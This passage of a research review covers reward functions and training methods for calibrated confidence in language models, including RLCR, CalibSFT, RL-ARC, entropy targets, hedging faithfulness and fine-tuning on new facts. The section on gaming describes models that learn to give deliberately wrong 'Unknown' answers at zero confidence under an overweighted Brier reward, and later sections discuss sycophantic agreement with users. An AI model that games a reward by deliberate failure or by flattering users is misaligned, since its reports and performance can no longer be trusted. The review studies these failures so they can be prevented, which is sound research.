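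Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out exactly which rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model can't gain by misstating its confidence or by answering badly on purpose if and only if:

- f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c at every confidence;
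- f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases;
- f(0) ≥ g(0), so that at zero confidence a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The equation balances the gain from stating slightly higher confidence when the answer is right against the loss when it is wrong. If the model's true chance of being right is c, the two cancel out on average when it states c, so a slight change in stated confidence brings no average gain. Requiring that f never falls and g never rises makes this point a maximum rather than a minimum.

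A model gains nothing from deliberate errors if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence. This ordering then holds at every other confidence, because a right answer's reward f can only rise with confidence and a wrong answer's reward g can only fall. When the model states its true chance p of being right, its average reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). This rate is never negative, so a better answer never reduces the average reward.

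This explains why the weight on the Brier score matters. If RLCR's reward weighted the Brier score by k, a right answer given with zero confidence would earn 1 − k and a wrong one would earn 0, so any k above 1 breaks the rule. For k = 2, a model that states its true chance p of being right earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In general, this happens when p is below 1 − 1/k. Even a weight of 1.25 would reward deliberately wrong answers on questions that the model has less than a 20% chance of getting right.

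### Gaming that targets hard questions

Tan and colleagues then looked for this behaviour in practice. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two paragraphs at random. The table gives the model's accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR (Brier weight 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
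| Brier weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a Brier weight of 2, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some replies were just "Unknown", with zero confidence. Selective gaming is harder to notice than a total collapse because accuracy on easy questions can rise during training and hide the loss on hard ones.

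The theory predicts when a model has an incentive to give up, but not whether it will. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero with a Brier weight of 2. On the easier BigMath problems, the same reward did no visible harm. On hard BigMath problems, many of which must have been below the 50% cut-off, accuracy was still 31.9%, against 32.3% for correctness-only training. Reinforcement learning changes a model in small steps, and a model that keeps trying may never learn that giving up earns more reward.

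The logarithmic score is also usable if its weight is small enough. With a weight of about 0.19, giving a deliberately wrong answer increases the model's expected reward only when its chance of being right is below about 1 in 75. Tan and colleagues saw no sign of gaming at this weight.

### Choosing which way to err

Many rewards satisfy these conditions, and all of them are highest when stated confidence is accurate. They differ in how much they penalize inaccurate confidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the table shows how much average reward a model loses by stating 90% or 50% confidence under RLCR and two other rewards that Tan and colleagues studied.

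| Reward | Stating 90% | Stating 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.130 | 0.047 |

RLCR penalizes both mistakes equally. The hybrid gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which penalizes overconfidence almost three times as much as underconfidence. A perfectly trained model would state 70% under any of the three rewards, but training is imperfect, and the remaining errors should lean towards the side with the smaller penalty.

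In experiments with three small models and four sets of questions, rewards that were more lenient towards overconfidence mostly produced more overconfident models. Correctness-only training, which doesn't penalize any stated confidence, produced the most overconfident ones. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted replies distorted the results. A developer could therefore choose the hybrid for a medical assistant, where overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence.

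That choice may reduce accuracy, since a reward that a model can't game may still be hard to learn from. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy under correctness-only training. But on the easy DeepMath problems, the hybrid reached only 33%, compared with 51% for RLCR and 53% for correctness-only training.

### Models that start with only a few numbers

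Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence level only if the model states it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies to each of a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of each model's replies stated a confidence below 50%, and the stated levels clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

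Wang and colleagues prove that a model is slow to learn to state a confidence it rarely states. If it states a certain confidence with probability π, the gradient towards that confidence is π times the amount by which its average reward exceeds the model's overall average. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 replies out of 100 and 30% in the other. Under the Brier score, the gradient towards 30% is about 0.004. If the model stated 30% in a fifth of its replies, the gradient would be about 0.068, or 16 times larger. For the same reason, a model that almost always abstains has trouble learning to try again.

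Training Qwen3 8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but didn't raise its AUROC. The model was switching between a few confidence values it used often, so that its average confidence matched its average accuracy, without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

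Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program checks the answers.
2. Each answer gets a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result, counted as 1 or 0. If the success rate is 20%, right answers get 60% and wrong ones get 10%.
3. The researchers pick equal numbers of answers for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, because the model gets many questions always right or always wrong.
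4. The model learns to imitate the confidence in all the chosen answers, but the reasoning only in the right ones, so it isn't trained to repeat its mistakes.

These targets still average to the success rate (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%), so the best single number to state for each question is unchanged. Unlike a target based on the success rate alone, they also teach the model to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Picking equal numbers of examples for each target distorts the frequencies, but it is meant to give reinforcement learning a wide range of confidence levels to choose from. The table gives averages over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions.

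| Qwen3 8B | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | General: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The combination did best on every measure except accuracy on general questions, where it came second. Wang and colleagues found similar gains with four other training methods, including Rewarding Doubt, and with Gemma 4 E2B. The supervised stage alone made the model worse at ranking its answers to general questions, so imitation was not a substitute for the reward.

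The poor starting point slows RLCR but doesn't prevent it from working. RLCR alone raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on these mathematics tests, a much better result than the flat curve during training suggests.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

RLCR scores only the model's confidence in its final answer, although a model may reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. In RL-ARC, Lee and Lee have the model also state r, its confidence in its reasoning, and they subtract a penalty from RLCR's reward. For a right answer, the penalty is proportional to (q − r)², where q is the model's confidence in the answer, which encourages the model to keep q and r close. For a wrong answer, the penalty is proportional to r², which discourages confidence in the reasoning behind it.

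They trained two models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems and six sets of other questions.

| Model and training | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.58 | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
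| Qwen3 8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

For the older model, RLCR was less accurate than correctness-only training, which reached 56.9% on mathematics, and RL-ARC recovered most of that loss. For the newer model, RL-ARC mainly improved discrimination.

Some of the improvement in ECE may come from a general push towards lower confidence, because accurate confidence no longer gets the highest reward once the extra penalties are added. For example, if both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, 0.20, by stating 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. If it states 50% for the answer, its average reward is at most about 0.19. Lowering an overconfident model's confidence brings it closer to the model's accuracy, even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.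 The results for Qwen2.5 7B on other questions fit this explanation, since ECE fell while AUROC stayed at 0.54.

Lee and Lee also tried each penalty separately on that model. The penalty for wrong answers gave the lowest ECE on other questions, 0.15, even though it doesn't involve the confidence in the answer. A model that has learned to state lower confidence in its reasoning probably states lower confidence in its answer too. The penalty for right answers gave about the same ECE as RLCR but slightly better accuracy and AUROC.

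### Using disagreement as the target

RLCR and Rewarding Doubt compare a model's stated confidence with whether a single answer is right, which is a noisy measure of the model's chance of being right. The three-stage method in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a smoother target based on how much a model's answers disagree.

First, the model answers each question several times, and a program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then calculates an entropy from the similarities between these lists, much like semantic entropy but without a second model to group the answers. Next, the researchers use graded answers to fit a curve that converts entropy into the probability that an answer is wrong. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to state that probability for an answer it has already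 written. The reward is 1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the one given by the curve, with distances below 0.05 counted as 0.05.

This simple distance works only because the target is a probability. If the target were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that was right 70% of the time would miss by 0.42 on average when stating 70% confidence, but by only 0.30 when stating 100%. Training on that reward would make the model overconfident.

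The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on two sets of trivia questions and also tested it on school mathematics.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Trivia: ECE | AUROC | School mathematics: ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The two rewards produced almost the same discrimination, so the advantage of the entropy target was in calibration. On school mathematics, the model trained with the Brier reward ranked its answers just as well, but its calibration error was ten times as large. Rescaling its stated confidence using a few graded mathematics problems might have closed much of that gap. The experiment covered only one model, so it's unclear how general the advantage is.

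The entropy target, like other methods based on agreement, misses errors that a model repeats in every sample, so training rewards high confidence in them. This may be why the Brier reward, which checks each answer, separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on the trivia questions.

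## Whether trained confidence holds on new subjects and in ordinary prose

RLCR and Rewarding Doubt worked best on questions like those in their training data. But users ask about many other subjects, and they rarely ask for a percentage. They can rely on a model's trained confidence only if it stays calibrated on subjects outside that data, and in ordinary sentences as well as numbers.

### From mathematics to trivia

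Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, claim that calibration learned on one subject transfers to another. They trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems and then asked it factual questions from SimpleQA. They describe its calibration error on these questions as "on par with frontier models", although it answered only 6% of them correctly.

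They define behavioural calibration as answering only when the model's confidence is above a threshold the user has chosen. At first they put the threshold in the prompt and set the penalty for errors to match it, following the exam rule of Kalai and colleagues. The model learned to refuse more often, but its refusals barely depended on the threshold, much like those of Moon's small models. They then had the model state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. The version they tested on SimpleQA uses the same reward as RLCR.

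On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, this training raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90 and cut calibration error from 0.63 to 0.18. Training that rewarded only correctness reached an AUROC of 0.79 and a calibration error of 0.56. Calibration error here is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins. The table shows the results on SimpleQA, and its last row is hypothetical.

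| SimpleQA | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 4B, after training | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Trained Qwen3 4B, if it always stated 6% | 5.8% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

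The last row keeps the trained model's answers but assigns every one 6% confidence. This almost eliminates calibration error and produces a far better Brier score than GPT-5's, but it doesn't help a user find the few right answers. A model can get an excellent calibration score on a hard test by assigning low confidence to every answer, so a low error on such a test would not be evidence of a general skill.

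However, the small trained model did not learn to doubt everything. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. That works out to about 52% for the small model, which was right 6% of the time, and almost 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right 55% of the time. Their calibration errors are similar even though Gemini was far more accurate. Grok 4's calibration error was a third lower, so the small model was not "on par" with it.

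The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 is better evidence of transfer, since rescaling could not have produced it. It is also useful in practice, as the published figures imply that, with a confidence threshold of 50%, the model's wrong answers would fall from at least 80 per 100 questions to between 40 and 46. Some ability to tell which answers are doubtful therefore carried over from mathematics to trivia, but the model's confidence was still miscalibrated on trivia.

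Their training method uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and these predictions show the same split when used as a confidence measure. On BeyondAIME, the critic's calibration error was only 0.06. On SimpleQA it was 0.67, although the AUROC was 0.73, slightly higher than for stated confidence.

Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. To support that, they would need the SimpleQA AUROC of a model trained on the same mathematics but rewarded only for correct answers, since such training also raised AUROC on BeyondAIME. They would also need the AUROC within groups of equally difficult questions, because a model could reach an AUROC of 0.70 by learning that obscure subjects are hard for every model.

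### Rating one answer and comparing two

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tests whether the effects of supervised fine-tuning transfer to new subjects and to a different way of expressing confidence. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B each answered every training question ten times. The researchers measured how often a model's ten answers agreed, looked up how accurate the model was at that level of agreement, and trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence.

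They also trained models to compare two questions and pick the one they were more likely to answer correctly. The training questions came from expert multiple-choice tests, school mathematics and trivia. The table shows how well GPT-4.1 mini then rated single answers on three other kinds of question, with AUROC first and ECE second.

| Test | Before training | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
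| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.63, 0.13 | 0.76, 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.18 | 0.69, 0.27 | 0.79, 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.15 |

Training models to rate answers helped much less on new subjects than on familiar ones. On new questions from the three training sets, it removed about 90% of the calibration error and raised AUROC by 0.17 on average. On the three new subjects, it removed about 15% of the error and raised AUROC by 0.05.

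Calibration got worse on questions about common misconceptions, possibly because of the choice of training questions. The researchers left out many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which made the training sets harder than the originals. The model may have learned a general level of confidence that was too low for an easier test. RLCR similarly left a model overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA.

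Learning to compare questions did not make the model better at rating answers, or vice versa. Steyvers and colleagues infer that a model learns these as separate routines rather than as two uses of one uncertainty signal. But a shared signal could still exist if training only teaches the model to express it in one form. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) supports that reading, because it found that calibration training mainly changed the late processing that turns an existing signal into a stated number. The two tasks also differ in timing, since the model picks between questions before answering them but rates an answer after writing it.

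Training on both tasks improved ratings in both models, but Llama did slightly worse at comparisons than when it was trained on comparisons alone. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence also changed with the phrasing of the request, though less in larger models. A developer who wants confidence in several forms should therefore train and test the model on each one.

### Hedges that match the model's own doubt

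Researchers can check whether a hedge such as "probably" fits the model's other answers to the same question, which is easier than judging whether the hedge is correct. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines a reply as faithful if its wording is as decisive as the model's confidence warrants. If a model is equally likely to give two contradictory answers, it should hedge whichever one it gives. The paper's measure penalises too much hedging as well as too little, and the models tested did poorly on it.

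In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model's wording reflect its uncertainty through supervised fine-tuning. They took the model's own answers, added hedges that matched how much its sampled answers disagreed, and trained the model on the result, aiming to leave the answers themselves unchanged. *MetaFaith* (2025) tried to get the same effect with prompts alone.

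*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* adds a reward for accurate self-judgment ("metacognitive" refers to judging one's own thinking). The training works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question and gives each sentence a confidence score.
2. A program estimates the model's own confidence in each sentence from how consistently its samples support it. An answer earns more reward if its stated scores are close to these estimates. It also earns reward for being correct, for factual calibration and for following the format.
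3. The model predicts what share of its scores will match the estimates.
4. If an answer is more faithful than the group average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its training signal by 2 minus the squared error of that prediction.

Suppose four of an answer's five scores match, a share of 0.8. The multiplier is then 2 if the model predicted 0.8 and 1.75 if it predicted 0.3.

The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested on ten tasks that included mathematics and SimpleQA. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrote the answers, replacing the scores with hedges. The table gives the average faithfulness over the ten tasks (1 is perfect), followed by accuracy.

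| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.60, 31% | 0.54, 55% |
| Prompting (*MetaFaith*) | 0.67, 28% | 0.63, 51% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Eikema and colleagues) | 0.66, 31% | 0.67, 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without self-judgment | 0.77, 40% | 0.51, 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84, 41% | 0.83, 57% |
| The same, rewritten with hedges | 0.82, 41% | 0.83, 57% |

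For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to make them more faithful. Transfer was especially good for Qwen, which scored at least 0.82 on every task with the self-judgment step. Without the step, its faithfulness rose to 0.75 on PopQA but averaged only 0.51 over the ten tasks, slightly lower than before training. The step added only 0.07 for Llama.

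These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from better self-judgment and how much from the extra weight the method gives to more faithful answers. Even a prediction that is off by half the scale gives a multiplier of 1.75, so almost every answer with above-average faithfulness gets nearly double weight.

Rewriting the scores as hedges barely reduced faithfulness, and human judges found the result far more natural than the supervised method's repetitive hedges. But a second model chose the hedges, so the experiment shows that the two models together can produce faithful prose, not that the trained model would hedge correctly in a chat by itself.

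### Why matching one's own doubt is not enough

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly faithful if it states that answer with certainty. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness tends to concentrate a model's probability on one answer, so it could make confident wording more faithful without making the answer more likely to be right.

Llama reported its own confidence more faithfully after metacognitive feedback than after reinforcement learning without self-judgment, but that confidence was a worse guide to accuracy. The researchers also used the Brier score, where lower is better, to measure how well agreement among samples predicted accuracy. Llama scored 0.26 after metacognitive feedback and 0.20 after reinforcement learning without self-judgment. Its accuracy was 41%, so assigning 41% confidence to every answer would have scored 0.24, better than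 the model's own confidence after metacognitive feedback. Qwen scored 0.19 after metacognitive feedback, so agreement among its samples did carry useful information.

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini to state its raw agreement, without first converting it to accuracy. On the three kinds of question used in training, ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 with the conversion, while AUROC was about the same. In one of their examples, eight matching answers out of ten correspond to an accuracy of only 35%, but a model that faithfully reported its agreement would say 80%.

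Faithfulness is still useful because a developer can rescale a model's accurate reports of how much its answers vary. But the rescaling may not work on a new subject.

### Calibrating what the reader believes

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so a single percentage can't describe the model's confidence in all of them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead defines calibration using the probabilities a reader assigns to the possible answers to a question after reading a related paragraph by the model. The model is calibrated for that reader if those probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, if a doctor reads a case note written by a calibrated model and then puts 60% on one diagnosis, that diagnosis should be right in 60% of such cases.

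They trained Llama 2 7B in two steps, using trivia questions turned into requests for a paragraph. To give the model practice in expressing doubt, they sampled many paragraphs for each request and had another model summarise them, stating a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared. They fine-tuned Llama on these summaries. They then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader, which extracted the possible answers from each paragraph and assigned them probabilities. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer.

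This reward encourages a model to mention alternatives. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. A paragraph that leads the reader to those same probabilities earns −0.67 on average, while one that leaves the reader 99% sure of A and 1% sure of B earns −1.85.

The trained model left readers with much better calibrated beliefs than a version of Llama trained for factuality did, with similar or better accuracy. This held for human readers on trivia and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. Band and colleagues also found that the model used a wide range of confidence levels rather than giving its average accuracy every time.

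The model was also better calibrated than the factuality-trained version when it wrote biographies, a task it had not been trained on. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, it gave 75% confidence that he was a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and said it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so readers learn that his birthplace is uncertain, but both suggestions are wrong. The biographies were more accurate than the factuality-trained model's, but the researchers attribute at least some of that to vaguer claims.

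When calibration is defined by the reader, a model calibrated for one group of readers may mislead another. A phrase such as "I believe" can suggest different probabilities to different people, and the experimenters told readers to ignore what they already knew.

### A score for every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, avoid this ambiguity by having the model write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. For training, a language model checks each sentence against web pages about the subject. One version uses DPO on pairs of answers that contain the same sentences. The preferred answer's scores match the fact-check, and the rejected answer's scores are random. Another version uses GRPO with a logarithmic reward.

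The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on descriptions of people, places and things that users had asked chatbots about, then tested it on new descriptions of that kind and on two other datasets. The trained models in the table rated the sentences of fixed answers, so their scores don't depend on text the models generate. The first number is calibration error, and the second is the rank correlation between confidence and factual accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

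| Llama 3 8B | Same kind as training | Biographies | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 0.06, 0.09 | 0.24, 0.01 | 0.24, 0.05 |
| Agreement among several long answers | 0.22, 0.57 | 0.30, 0.64 | 0.23, 0.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15, 0.51 | 0.26, 0.56 | 0.26, 0.53 |
| GRPO | 0.03, 0.57 | 0.04, 0.65 | 0.06, 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.05, 0.60 | 0.07, 0.66 | 0.02, 0.63 |

With direct prompting, the calibration error on the first set was only 0.06, even though confidence had almost no relation to accuracy. On the other two sets, the error was four times as large.

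Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to rank sentences well on all three sets, but its calibration got worse on the new ones. With reinforcement learning, both ranking and calibration held up on the new sets. The transfer was better than Steyvers and colleagues found, but the new sets were closer to the training data, since all three sets involve writing encyclopaedic descriptions. The method rated the test answers about 20 times faster than the agreement-based one. It also worked on short trivia questions, where it came close to Rewarding Doubt.

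Checking every sentence is harder in mathematics, where graders usually know only the final answer. Wu and colleagues had their model give a confidence for each step of a solution, combined these into one number, and rewarded the model when that number matched whether the final answer was right. Multiplying the confidences worked poorly. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined confidence of 11%, so the model can be rewarded on a wrong solution without giving any step a low confidence. Using the lowest step confidence as the combined number means at least one step must get a low score. With this rule, AUROC for single steps rose from 0.62 before training to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication. Calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.26, so the confidence scores were still far from accurate.

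### Pressure from users and further training

A model's confidence should stay accurate when users disagree with it, as they often do. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked ordinary chat models questions and then tried to persuade them to change their answers. On trivia questions, the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.42 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.44 to 0.58 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.26 to 0.31 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and it was overconfident in its new answers.

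Older commercial models had the same problem. *PARROT* (2025) found that GPT-4 often adopted a false claim and defended it with great certainty. Its confidence in the false claim rose by 0.69, while its confidence in the correct answer fell by 0.51. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that stated confidence can also change with the length of the conversation rather than with the evidence, though this happened mostly in one model, Qwen2.5 7B. P(True) was steadier and still ranked right answers above wrong ones later in the conversation.

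Training on conversations can improve calibration. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers trained a small network to estimate confidence from Llama's activations at each turn. The network's ECE on trivia was 0.05 before the user objected and 0.02 afterwards. But its overall Brier score was 0.20, only slightly better than the 0.22 for token probability, so it probably corrected the level of confidence more than it improved the ranking of answers. The network did not change the confidence that Llama stated in its replies.

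Later training could undo good calibration too, especially if it rewards agreement with users. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3 8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt and for sounding certain. Despite the title, calibration hardly changed. The ECE of the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). This is weak evidence that calibration is robust, because the training may not have made the model much more sycophantic. The model had often corrected the planted answers before training, and 750 steps may have been too few to change that.

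Neither the persuasion experiments nor Sahoo's began with a model that had learned to state its confidence accurately. A direct test would be to train a model with a method such as RLCR, then apply ordinary preference training and measure AUROC and ECE again, before and after a user objects to its answers. Preference training tends to reward answers that sound sure, so it would probably make the model's stated confidence somewhat less accurate. A developer can reduce that risk by putting confidence training last, or by continuing to reward accurate confidence during the later stages.

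## What post-training can do about facts the model never learned

A model can answer wrongly because it never learned a fact, or because it learned the fact but fails to recall it. Training the model to report its confidence helps in both cases, but correcting the answer takes a different remedy in each.

### Missing, not stored or hard to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. A model could miss it for any of these reasons:

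- The pre-training text never mentioned the concert. Training then has to supply the fact, or teach the model to abstain or search.
- The text mentioned it too rarely for the model to store it. The remedies are the same, except that the developer already has the text.
- The model stored the fact but can't recall it from this question. Training can then improve recall without adding any information.

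To find out which failures are common, Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article up to the point where the fact appears, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the model's replies were right in either test. They counted it as known only if the model met the same threshold on four separate questions without the article, two of which asked for the fact in reverse (the club instead of the band).

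GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly 26% to 34% when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. Smaller models stored fewer facts. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

Rare facts were mainly a recall problem for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the stored facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones directly but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

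Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four others. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would meet the first standard 99% of the time and the second only 66% of the time. The effect of reasoning is stronger evidence that recall is a real bottleneck. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Wikipedia is also an easy case, since developers are likely to favour it in pre-training, whereas a company's internal documents or last week's news will mostly be missing.

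### What happens when fine-tuning teaches new facts

Schulman warned in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know would teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions generated from the database Wikidata. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then sorted the questions into four categories based on these answers.

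| Category | Top answers | Random samples | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | always right | any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | sometimes right | any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

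They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested it on other questions, which it had to answer from what it had learned in pre-training.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the data barely changed this peak accuracy. After 50 passes the model had memorised all the examples, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. The drop was larger when the data contained more unknown facts.

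A straight line described the damage well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should cost 0.5 × 8.3, or about 4.2 percentage points. The measured fall from the peak was from 43.0% to 38.8%. Some damage also spread to kinds of question that were not in the training data, though the coefficient there was only −3.0.

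In the most extreme version, the model trained only on unknown facts. At its peak, it still answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly, but after 50 passes through the training data, it answered 55.8% correctly.

### Lost facts or a learned habit

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman expected. Later experiments point to another cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the effect in three open models. As Qwen2.5 1.5B learned 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

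They then taught the model invented places and their countries. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were codes. If the cause were a general habit of answering without knowledge, accuracy should have fallen equally in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues blame interference. They argue that the model represents Bergadena much like Milan, so an update that links Bergadena to Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a similar finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

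Interference is a good explanation for the model's lost answers, but it doesn't refute Schulman. A model could learn to make up countries only for places whose names look like codes, which would also leave its answers about real places unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues also counted only questions the model had answered correctly before, while Schulman was worried about questions it never could answer.

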